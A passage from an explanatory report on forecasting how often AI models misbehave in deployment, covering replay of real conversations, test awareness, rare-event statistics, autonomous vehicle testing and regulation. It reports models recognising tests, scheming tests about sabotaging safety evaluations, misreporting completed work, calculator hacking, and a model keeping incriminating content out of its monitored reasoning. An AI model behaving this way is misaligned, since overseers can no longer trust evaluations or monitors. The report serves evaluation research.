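The first factor reflects only a difference in messages. The second reflects the difference between replay and real use, for the same model and period. The two can partly cancel, or fully cancel if one doubles the estimate and the other halves it.

The second factor caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful replay, the worst error factor would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Tools make replays less faithful, because a web search may return different results a month later. But the researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a fault they have since corrected. Their breakdown does not separate the effects of these two causes.

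The result is weak evidence about much older messages, because the messages sent to GPT-5.2 were only 6 to 13 weeks old when the measurement of GPT-5.4 began. Weekly rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one release than they typically changed between releases. This suggests that the most recent messages are the best to replay, though OpenAI was also changing the model's standing instructions during those weeks.

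### Replaying work that depends on tools

Coding agents are harder to replay than chats, because a single task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files. An unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the response to each command.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. A judge, also a language model, compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The share rose to 49.5% when the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A share of 50% means the judge cannot tell the two apart, either because the simulation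 is realistic or because the judge is poor. The researchers tried to guard against a poor judge by improving the judge and the simulator in turn.

The simulations have been somewhat less realistic for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a simulation of internal coding work in which the judge picked the simulated continuation 42.6% of the time.

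### What recent, representative messages are worth

Outside evaluators cannot obtain private ChatGPT conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines a substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models at the time, to people who agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

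Because OpenAI knows the real rates, its researchers could measure how much less accurate forecasts from the older messages were. They replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with each new model and used the same graders as before. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private messages. If a behaviour occurs 20 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast that is off by a factor of 1.75 would be about 11 or 35, and one that is off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 8 or 49. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

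For ordinary chat, messages two or three years old still give a rough idea of which failures are common. Predictions were much less accurate for six behaviours linked to tools and longer tasks, such as misreporting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll put the raw errors for these six at about 37 times those of the other categories. A few very large errors probably inflate that figure, because the average error factor across all the misalignment categories, most of which are among the six, was 3.6.

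WildChat's content makes the weakness plausible. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Harassment can occur in a chat from 2023 much as it does today, but a model can misreport a long task only if someone has given it one. In at least one exception, WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about its real rate.

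Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works out its answer. In the study by Williams and colleagues, hiding this text from the graders raised the average error factor for misalignment on WildChat from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Newer models may also have trained on WildChat, which has been public since 2024.

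### Tests that a model can recognise

Realistic inputs also matter because a language model may behave differently if something in its input indicates a test. The score then measures how the model behaves during tests, and running more tests of the same kind does not correct this bias.

Williams and colleagues measured the problem in GPT-5.2 by having a separate copy of the model classify each conversation as a test or real use. They also used other monitors to search the chain of thought for statements about being in an alignment test (a test of whether the model acts as its developer intends) and for any reasoning about oversight or grading.

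| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

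On every traditional test, the detector classified 98.9% to 100% of runs as tests. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms on real conversations involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

A model can recognise a test without this distorting the result. It has little reason to solve a mathematics problem differently because the problem comes from a competition, but it may have a reason to hide deception from an examiner. The 26.8% rate for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one large test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 43.7%. It was below 5% in most of the others.

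Studies from outside OpenAI confirm that models can tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of each of six models. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model too often said it was being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that instructions that bring out this ability in one family of models work less well in another, and that a fixed set of instructions can understate the ability by up to 0.08 in AUC. OpenAI's figure of about 5% comes from one detector, so it does not rule out that another model could tell replayed conversations from real use.

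In the experiments of *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told that they were in real use still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%. More realistic surroundings help somewhat. Anthropic, another AI developer, gave its automated testing tool Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code. A judge then mistook the simulated coding session for the real one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the tested model criticises several possible next steps of a simulation, which then continues with the most realistic one. Combining this with a realistic coding environment worked better than either technique alone.

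Replay may be losing some of its advantage. OpenAI found signs of test awareness in the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so the difference between simulated and original rates reflects both the simulation and differences between models. On these 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The gap was similar after excluding tasks in which either model showed test awareness.

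However, the flags depend on the models' written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so part of the apparent improvement could be due to the monitor missing misbehaviour.

### What replay leaves out

Replay can test a model only on messages that people sent to an earlier one. If a new model can book travel or work for days without supervision, people will send it requests that the old records don't contain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model built for long-running tasks, they found failures that existing tests had missed, so the company paused access.

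Replayed conversations can also miss some present uses. The ChatGPT study excluded users who do not let OpenAI train on their data, temporary chats, corporate accounts, conversations with attached files and all use through other companies' software. If a hospital builds a service on the same model, replaying more ChatGPT messages gives it no direct evidence of how the model will behave with its patients.

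OpenAI also does not expect replaying conversations to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Statistical methods can help measure rarer failures with the same sample, but only in situations that the sampled messages can lead to.

The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers calculate that this rules out any new kind more common than about 1 in 35,000, assuming that there are at most ten new kinds and that the audit catches any that occur at least ten times. At a million replies a day, a behaviour just below that limit would still occur almost 30 times a day.

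### Representative samples and stress tests

A representative sample measures how often a model fails in ordinary use, while a stress test measures how often it fails in a chosen situation, which may be rare. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a certain dangerous request, and the model complies half the time. A replay of 200,000 conversations has an 82% chance of containing no such request. A stress test with 100 such requests would produce about 50 failures, but it would not show how often people make the request. A developer needs both the frequency of the request and the model's failure rate on it to calculate the overall rate in use, which is one failure in two million conversations.

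Williams and colleagues tried to convert stress-test results directly into rates, using the relation between the two in three earlier models:

log(rate in use) = α × log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

The formula is fragile because it has two unknowns and three data points for each category. For help with non-violent crime, it predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, while replay predicted 12.0. The real rate was 11.4. Replay scored better than the formula in six of nine categories. The researchers do not count this result as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the formula's inputs after seeing the outcomes.

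Replaying past conversations can rank models in nearly the same order as testing them in invented high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll had a judge look for any misbehaviour in replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, then compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, which uses invented situations. The two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs formed by the 11 models in both. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether replies to everyday prompts reveal something about dangerous behaviour or Petri's overall score depends mostly on ordinary failures. Newer models also tended to score better on both, so general progress could explain much of the agreement. A similar ranking does not show that a model is safe in the rare situations that Petri simulates.

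### Later forecasts and outside checks

OpenAI has continued to use replay, but in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) it called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. According to the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts after release because it had changed the replay software since making them. GPT-5.4 therefore remains the best test of how well replay predicts absolute rates.

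Comparisons between two replayed models are probably more reliable, because faults in the software affect both. For internal coding work, replay indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would seriously misbehave more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real use later showed an increase of similar size.

No group outside OpenAI appears to have repeated the forecasting study. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% success rate for large changes but omits that the method failed to beat a forecast of unchanged rates. Outsiders could replay WildChat conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the results with OpenAI's published rates if they had graders that label replies the way OpenAI's do.

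Organisations can also replay their own records of using a model, without relying on a developer's private data. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compared simulated tests with real coding sessions by staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, to help find out whether the task or the surrounding software lets a model recognise a test. The institute could also replay these sessions to forecast a model's behaviour, then check the forecast against its own later use.

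## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test set

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1 million, but it should occur about 100 times in a billion. If a test of 1 million conversations finds no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations.

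Estimating a failure rate to within 30% at 90% confidence requires about 30 observed failures, because the relative margin of error after k failures is roughly 1.645/√k. If the failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a tester would need about 300 million test conversations to see that many.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate the probability of an output that random sampling would almost never produce. The models were tiny, the inputs were artificial (random hexadecimal digits, for example), and the rare event was that the model chose one particular token, a word or piece of a word. Wu and Hilton ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities and selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could then use about 65,000 runs.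 Importance sampling gave the best estimates.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws test cases from a distribution Q in which failures are common, then weights the results to recover the failure rate under the distribution of interest, P:

failure rate = E_P[ F(x) ] = E_Q[ F(x) × P(x) / Q(x) ]

F(x) is 1 if the system fails on case x and 0 otherwise. Leest and colleagues used the same kind of weight on old customer records, but they were limited to the records that existed, while here the tester chooses Q.

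Suppose a simulated car meets hail on 1 trip in 10,000, crashes on 1% of those trips and never crashes otherwise. Its crash rate is 1 in a million, so a tester would need about 10 million random trips to see ten crashes. If the tester makes it hail on half of all trips, about 2,000 trips are enough. Each trip with hail gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 10 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or 1 in a million.

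The weighted estimate is right on average as long as Q gives some probability to every case in which the system can fail, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the car also crashes on 1 in 100,000 trips without hail, so its true crash rate is about 11 in a million. The test includes only 1,000 trips without hail, so there is a 99% chance that none of them ends in a crash. The tester then reports about 1 in a million, 11 times too low. In the remaining 1% of tests, a crash without hail has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, 90 times too high. These errors cancel over many tests, but a tester who runs only one sees no sign that the estimate is wrong.

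### Rare replies to the same request

A language model normally picks each token at random, using probabilities it has calculated, so it can answer the same request in many ways. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. For each request, they compared each model's reply when it always picked the most likely token with 10,000 of its random replies.

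| Model | Requests with a harmful reply when the model picks the likeliest tokens | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Importance sampling suits this problem because testers can compute the weights it needs from the probabilities a model assigns to its replies. Angell and colleagues drew replies from an altered version of each model that gave harmful replies more often. They weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. A harmful reply that rare has only a 5% chance of appearing in 500 ordinary samples. Overall, the method matched ordinary sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth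 as many samples.

The evidence is weaker for the rarest replies. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, which have a 37% chance of missing a reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They left out requests for which no harmful reply appeared, so the remaining sampled frequencies tend to be too high for such rare replies. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to check with any practical amount of ordinary sampling.

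Grading errors also matter more when the event is rare. Angell and colleagues used another language model to classify replies as harmful or harmless. If such a classifier wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will be measured as 11 in 10,000. The method also needs access to the tested model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial systems. The researchers tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

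A model's probability of giving a harmful reply to one request is a poor guide to its probability for similar requests. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

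Subset simulation, which engineers developed for small failure probabilities, replaces one rare event with a series of less rare ones. Let F₁, F₂, …, F_m be increasingly severe events, each of which can happen only if the one before it does. Then

P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_{m−1})

Subset simulation treats a small probability as the product of larger ones, such as 1 in a million as the product of six probabilities of 1 in 10. The tester runs 1,000 random cases and keeps the most severe tenth. The least severe case kept sets a threshold. The tester then makes small random changes to the kept cases to produce new ones, accepting a change only if the result is at least as severe as the threshold. The most severe tenth of the new collection sets the next threshold. If each later step takes 900 new runs, six steps take 5,500, while ordinary sampling would need about 30 million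 runs for a margin of error of 30%. Subset simulation's margin may be wider, because every step adds its own error and the altered cases resemble each other.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 12 language models with a method called RareTrap. It measures how often a model produces a reply of at least 20,000 tokens or gets stuck repeating itself, both of which waste computing power. RareTrap needs only a model's replies, so it also works on commercial models. It generates each prompt by converting 200 random numbers into a string of 40 tokens, using a small language model's numerical representations of tokens. Changing the numbers slightly gives a related prompt.

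For example, the longest tenth of Qwen3-14B's replies to random prompts had at least 330 tokens. Among prompts whose replies were at least that long, the longest tenth of replies had at least 562 tokens. Among prompts whose replies reached 562 tokens, 39.4% of replies reached 20,000. The estimated probability that a reply to a random prompt reaches 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394, or about 0.39%, based on 2,800 runs.

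The method used between 200 and 3,700 runs per estimate. It stopped at 200 if at least 20 of the first 200 prompts caused the failure, because ordinary sampling is good enough in that case. It stopped there in 16 of the 40 tests on open models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort produced a reply of 20,000 tokens or more for about 1 prompt in 3,000, and GPT-5.4 at its highest setting did so for 1 in 76. Phi-4-reasoning did so for every prompt tried.

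Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with ordinary sampling in four cases, running RareTrap five times in each. In each case, the average of the five estimates fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover. They also note that the estimates can be biased when many replies have the same severity score, for example because they are equally long.

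Subset simulation needs a severity score that rises as inputs get closer to the failure. Reply length works because a prompt that produces a fairly long reply can be a step towards one that produces an endless reply. But if a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains an exact password, and responds normally when one letter is wrong, no intermediate threshold leads towards the failure and the method would probably miss it.

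*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation, to a model's internal activations instead of its prompts.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Both methods estimate probabilities by producing examples of the failure. A tester can also forecast how bad the worst query in a much larger collection will be. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose probability of a harmful reply is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

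1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues applied this formula to 30% of their reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. They split the rewordings at random, so both parts included versions of the same requests. The result therefore doesn't show how well the forecast works for new kinds of request.

The formula is no help if no test query exceeds τ, because the observed F(τ) is then 1 and the forecast is zero. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar extremes, offers a way to extend the curve. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, convert each query's probability p of producing the unwanted output into a score:

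ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is close to a straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. If ψₙ is the score that one query in n exceeds, then

ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b

Once a and b are known, the formula gives a score for any n, and the score gives a probability.

The line means that if the worst query's failure probability is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-worst fails with probability 10⁻⁴ and the worst with probability 10⁻², so the exponent has halved. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will fail with probability 10⁻¹, or 10%, and the worst of 100,000 with probability 10^(−0.5), or about 32%. Results from a test in which no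 query fails more than 1% of the time can therefore be used to predict that a larger set will contain a query that often fails.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, and also forecast two other measures of risk. For comparison, they made the same forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table shows their average errors converted into factors, so a factor of 10 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

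| Forecast | Error of the line through the ten highest scores | Error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 queries | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |

Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error overall was a factor of 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of 10 must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is usually tiny, so even an error that large can concern a negligible risk. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous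 for safety than those that are too high, and these were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasts based on a bell curve.

A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku was more realistic. It counted any reply containing a key piece of information and estimated the probability of such replies by repeated sampling. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and they were right about whether it would exceed 50% in three-quarters of cases.

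These results cover at most a thousandfold extrapolation, and the test queries came from the same source as those in the larger collection. If one user in 100,000 has a new trick, a test of 1,000 users has only a 1% chance of including it, so the ten highest scores will probably not reflect it. Jones and colleagues suggest using past queries or a small trial release to match real use, but did not test how accurate the forecasts remain when the queries change.

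### What a search for failures can show

Red teaming means searching for inputs that make a system fail. One such input disproves the claim that the system never fails that way, and it gives the developer a case to fix. It doesn't give a failure rate, because the searchers chose it for its effect. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁸⁸ possible strings of 40 tokens, and a search might find one that causes a harmful reply but that no user would ever type.

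An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can fail because it targets the wrong kind of attack or stops before finding the worst input. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string of fixed length. Finding an input that produces a particular 256-bit string is practically impossible, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate, at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

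For deliberate misuse, the effort needed to cause a failure can be more informative than how often ordinary users encounter it. Attackers who find a prompt that causes the failure can share it, after which the prompt is no longer rare. They can also repeat a request. If a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 attempts.

A search for failures can also estimate how often they occur if the tester can calculate importance weights. Wu and Hilton showed this by adapting a method for finding prompts that break a model's safeguards. Each weight requires the input's probability under the search method and its probability under the distribution of interest. Wu and Hilton could calculate both because they had invented their input distributions, but nobody has a formula for the probability that a real user will type a given message.

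### Every estimate depends on an input distribution

RareTrap shows that an estimated failure rate can depend heavily on how the prompts are chosen. Eshra and colleagues tested NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B on prompts generated from its own token representations, and it produced a reply of at least 20,000 tokens 54.5% of the time. On prompts generated from a small Qwen model's token representations, it did so 0.93% of the time. Both estimates can be correct because they describe different collections of prompts. Eshra and colleagues write that their probabilities should be read as controlled measures for comparing models on the same prompts, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence." A different set of prompts could also change how the models rank.

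To estimate the failure rate in deployment, a tester can start from real messages and apply importance sampling only to the replies, so they don't need a formula for what users type. The overall failure rate is the average probability of a bad reply across a random sample of messages. Angell and colleagues propose a step in this direction, which is to apply their method to a model of ordinary user prompts.

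OpenAI's replay method can miss rare failures, and importance sampling would partly fix this. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. If every message is equally likely to trigger it, importance sampling on a few hundred replayed messages could reveal it. But the rate would be the same if one message in 10 million always triggered the failure. A replay of 1 million messages would then probably not include that message, and sampling more replies wouldn't help.

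### Making dangerous traffic common

Researchers who test self-driving cars can also write down the input distribution, because they build the simulated traffic themselves. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) began with simulated cars that behave like human drivers in recorded traffic. They trained a neural network to decide when one of these cars should do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the tested car, while the others drive normally. The approach extends Feng, Yan and colleagues' *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), which also inserted occasional dangerous manoeuvres into otherwise natural traffic.

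Training the network is difficult because most driving contains no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded the moments when no crash was close and joined the rest. On a simulated two-lane highway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps.

Importance weights correct for the extra danger. The weight of a simulated drive is

w = Π_k P(u_k | s_k) / Q(u_k | s_k)

Here s_k is the traffic situation at time step k, u_k is what the surrounding cars do, P is the probability of that behavior in natural traffic, and Q is its probability in the altered simulation. If a human driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in at some moment and the simulation raises this to 1 in 5, that moment contributes a factor of 0.0005. If the simulation changes no other probabilities, a crash that follows counts as 0.0005 of a crash.

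In the highway simulation, each test covered 400 metres. The tested car crashed in about 1 in 310 tests in the altered traffic and 1 in 6.3 million in natural traffic. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. Reaching a margin of 30% took an average of 91,000 tests in the altered traffic and 190 million in natural traffic, about 2,100 times as many. The same altered traffic worked about as well for a second driving model without further training. This is better evidence than most studies of rare events can offer, because the researchers also ran more than 200 million natural tests to check the estimate.

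They then tested a real car on two tracks in Michigan. It ran the open-source driving system Autoware and reacted to simulated cars around it. The estimates reached a margin of 30% after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, where natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports a 99.99% reduction in test miles. That fits the track tests, but the 2,100-fold saving on the simulated highway is a 99.95% reduction.

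A later method, from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, picks the car that should misbehave by calculating

criticality = P(manoeuvre) × P(crash | manoeuvre)

for every possible manoeuvre of each nearby car and adding up the results. It changes the behaviour of the car with the highest total. The crash probability comes from a model of human driving, since the testers treat the self-driving system as a sealed box.

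This creates the risk illustrated by the crashes without hail. A self-driving car may fail in situations that are easy for people, and the simulation doesn't make those situations more common. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same team tested a newer version of Autoware in about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban course. The software crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The tests also exposed faults that nobody had listed in advance. In one, the car got stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle entered at a particular position. Autoware's developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

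At that crash rate, though, about 10,000 miles of natural simulated traffic would produce 30 crashes, enough to estimate the rate with a 30% margin of error. The result shows that Autoware was unsafe on this course, but it doesn't show how well the method works on a car that crashes as rarely as a good human driver.

### How realistic is the simulator?

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the altered traffic, after weighting, gives the same crash rate on average as the natural simulated traffic. If the natural simulation is wrong, the estimates will have the same error. For example, if drivers who run red lights cause all of a car's crashes, and the simulator contains half as many of these drivers as real roads do, the estimated crash rate will be half the true one, however many tests the researchers run.

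Ordinary driving records contain few crashes, so a simulator built from them can reproduce normal traffic well and still get the crash rate wrong. Liu and colleagues address this by giving simulated drivers human lapses, such as briefly failing to notice a neighbouring car. They adjust how often each kind of lapse occurs until the mix of simulated crashes resembles accident statistics. The simulated human drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because the researchers had tuned the simulator to crash data. It also can't show that people will drive the same way around a driverless car. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, which describes another simulator designed to reproduce real crash rates, warns that they may not.

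A simulation can also omit parts of the car and its surroundings. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, bypassing the software that interprets camera and laser data, so their crash rate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect something. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the shape of the road but not the weather. Such a simulator contains no floods, so it could not have revealed how Waymo's cars would respond to a flooded road.

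Testers can instead begin with recorded driving. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) select test cases from a very large study of everyday driving so that they are representative but also cover high-risk situations. Recordings contain real human behaviour, but the recorded drivers cannot react to the car being tested, because it was not there when the recording was made.

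A developer can check a simulator against events common enough to count on real roads, such as hard braking and near misses. If the simulated and real rates of these events differ, the estimated crash rate is suspect too. Matching rates are weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because a crash can depend on a lapse or a sensor fault that is absent from most near misses.

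## What regulators require and what evaluators report

With the methods described so far, testers choose which conditions to test and what failure rate to accept. For critical uses, a regulator or standards body could make these choices instead. The main rules for high-risk AI in Europe, medical devices in the United States and road vehicles mostly leave the choices to the developer, who must then justify them.

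| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US guidance on medical devices | ISO 21448, road vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative test data | Required | Recommended | Developer justifies how the tests cover the scenarios |
| Worst-case tests | Resilience required, but no defined worst case | Tests in clinically relevant conditions recommended | Search for unsafe scenarios required |
| Declared operating conditions | Intended purpose and known limits | Intended use | Operational design domain |
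| Monitoring after release | Required | Recommended | Required |
| Required failure rate | Developer sets it before testing | No binding figure | Developer sets it |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's testing requirements apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or diagnose patients. Test data for these systems must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors", according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the law as of July 2026. The data must also reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of the intended use. A developer that sells a diagnostic model to rural clinics could therefore hardly rely on records from one university hospital.

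The article does not define "sufficiently", and representative data can be a poor test of the worst case. If 0.5% of a clinic's patients belong to some group, a representative test set of 2,000 patients includes about ten of them. Even if the model gets all ten right, its error rate in that group could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To narrow that range, a tester has to add patients from the group, which makes the test set less representative overall. Article 10 allows this, because several datasets can meet its criteria together. The tester should then report results for each dataset separately, because pooling X-rays from two hospitals inflated the AUC in the study by Zech and colleagues.

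Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and systems that are "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Neither phrase defines the conditions over which to calculate a worst case. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Article 13 also requires them to state its robustness and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect either, which comes close to declaring the system's operating conditions.

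The European Commission's *Article 9* comes closest to requiring a failure rate. It calls for testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. A developer has to choose the threshold before testing, so it can't set one just below the model's score. Two competitors could still choose very different thresholds, and the one with the laxer threshold would need far fewer tests to show that its system meets it.

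Technical standards were meant to supply more detail, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites this delay among its reasons. Articles 9, 10 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, none of the three applies yet. They will not apply directly to self-driving cars, which come under separate vehicle law.

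A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Distribution shift alone does not end the exemption, so a sepsis model at a private European hospital would remain exempt even if a change in patients made it unreliable, as happened at Michigan.

Developers of systems the Act covers must also monitor them after release. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, reports that the Commission must publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan by September 2027, rather than adopt a binding template as previously required.

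### Medical devices and road vehicles

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relies more on recommendations. In 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles include using data that represent the intended patients, testing in clinically relevant conditions and monitoring deployed models.

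In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what developers should submit before they market a device. The agency's announcement describes an approach covering a product's whole life, including deployment and maintenance. The recommendations are nonbinding, so they cannot require every device to meet a minimum accuracy.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on planned changes to AI devices. A developer submits a plan describing the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission, such as retraining a model after hospitals buy new scanners. The FDA does not review each retrained version before release, so patients depend on the tests in the plan.

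ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken, for example when a car misinterprets an unusual scene. It sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. If a known scenario is unsafe, the developer has to improve the vehicle or restrict its use, as Waymo did when it tightened its weather limits after the flood. The developer must also search for unknown unsafe scenarios, for example by driving on varied roads or running randomised simulations. Each developer defines what risk is acceptable and how much testing would show that the vehicle meets that level, since the standard sets no failure rate.

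Nobody can list the scenarios that nobody has thought of, but testers can roughly estimate how often new ones will occur. By the Good–Turing formula, the probability that the next encounter is of a new kind is about

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of encounters)

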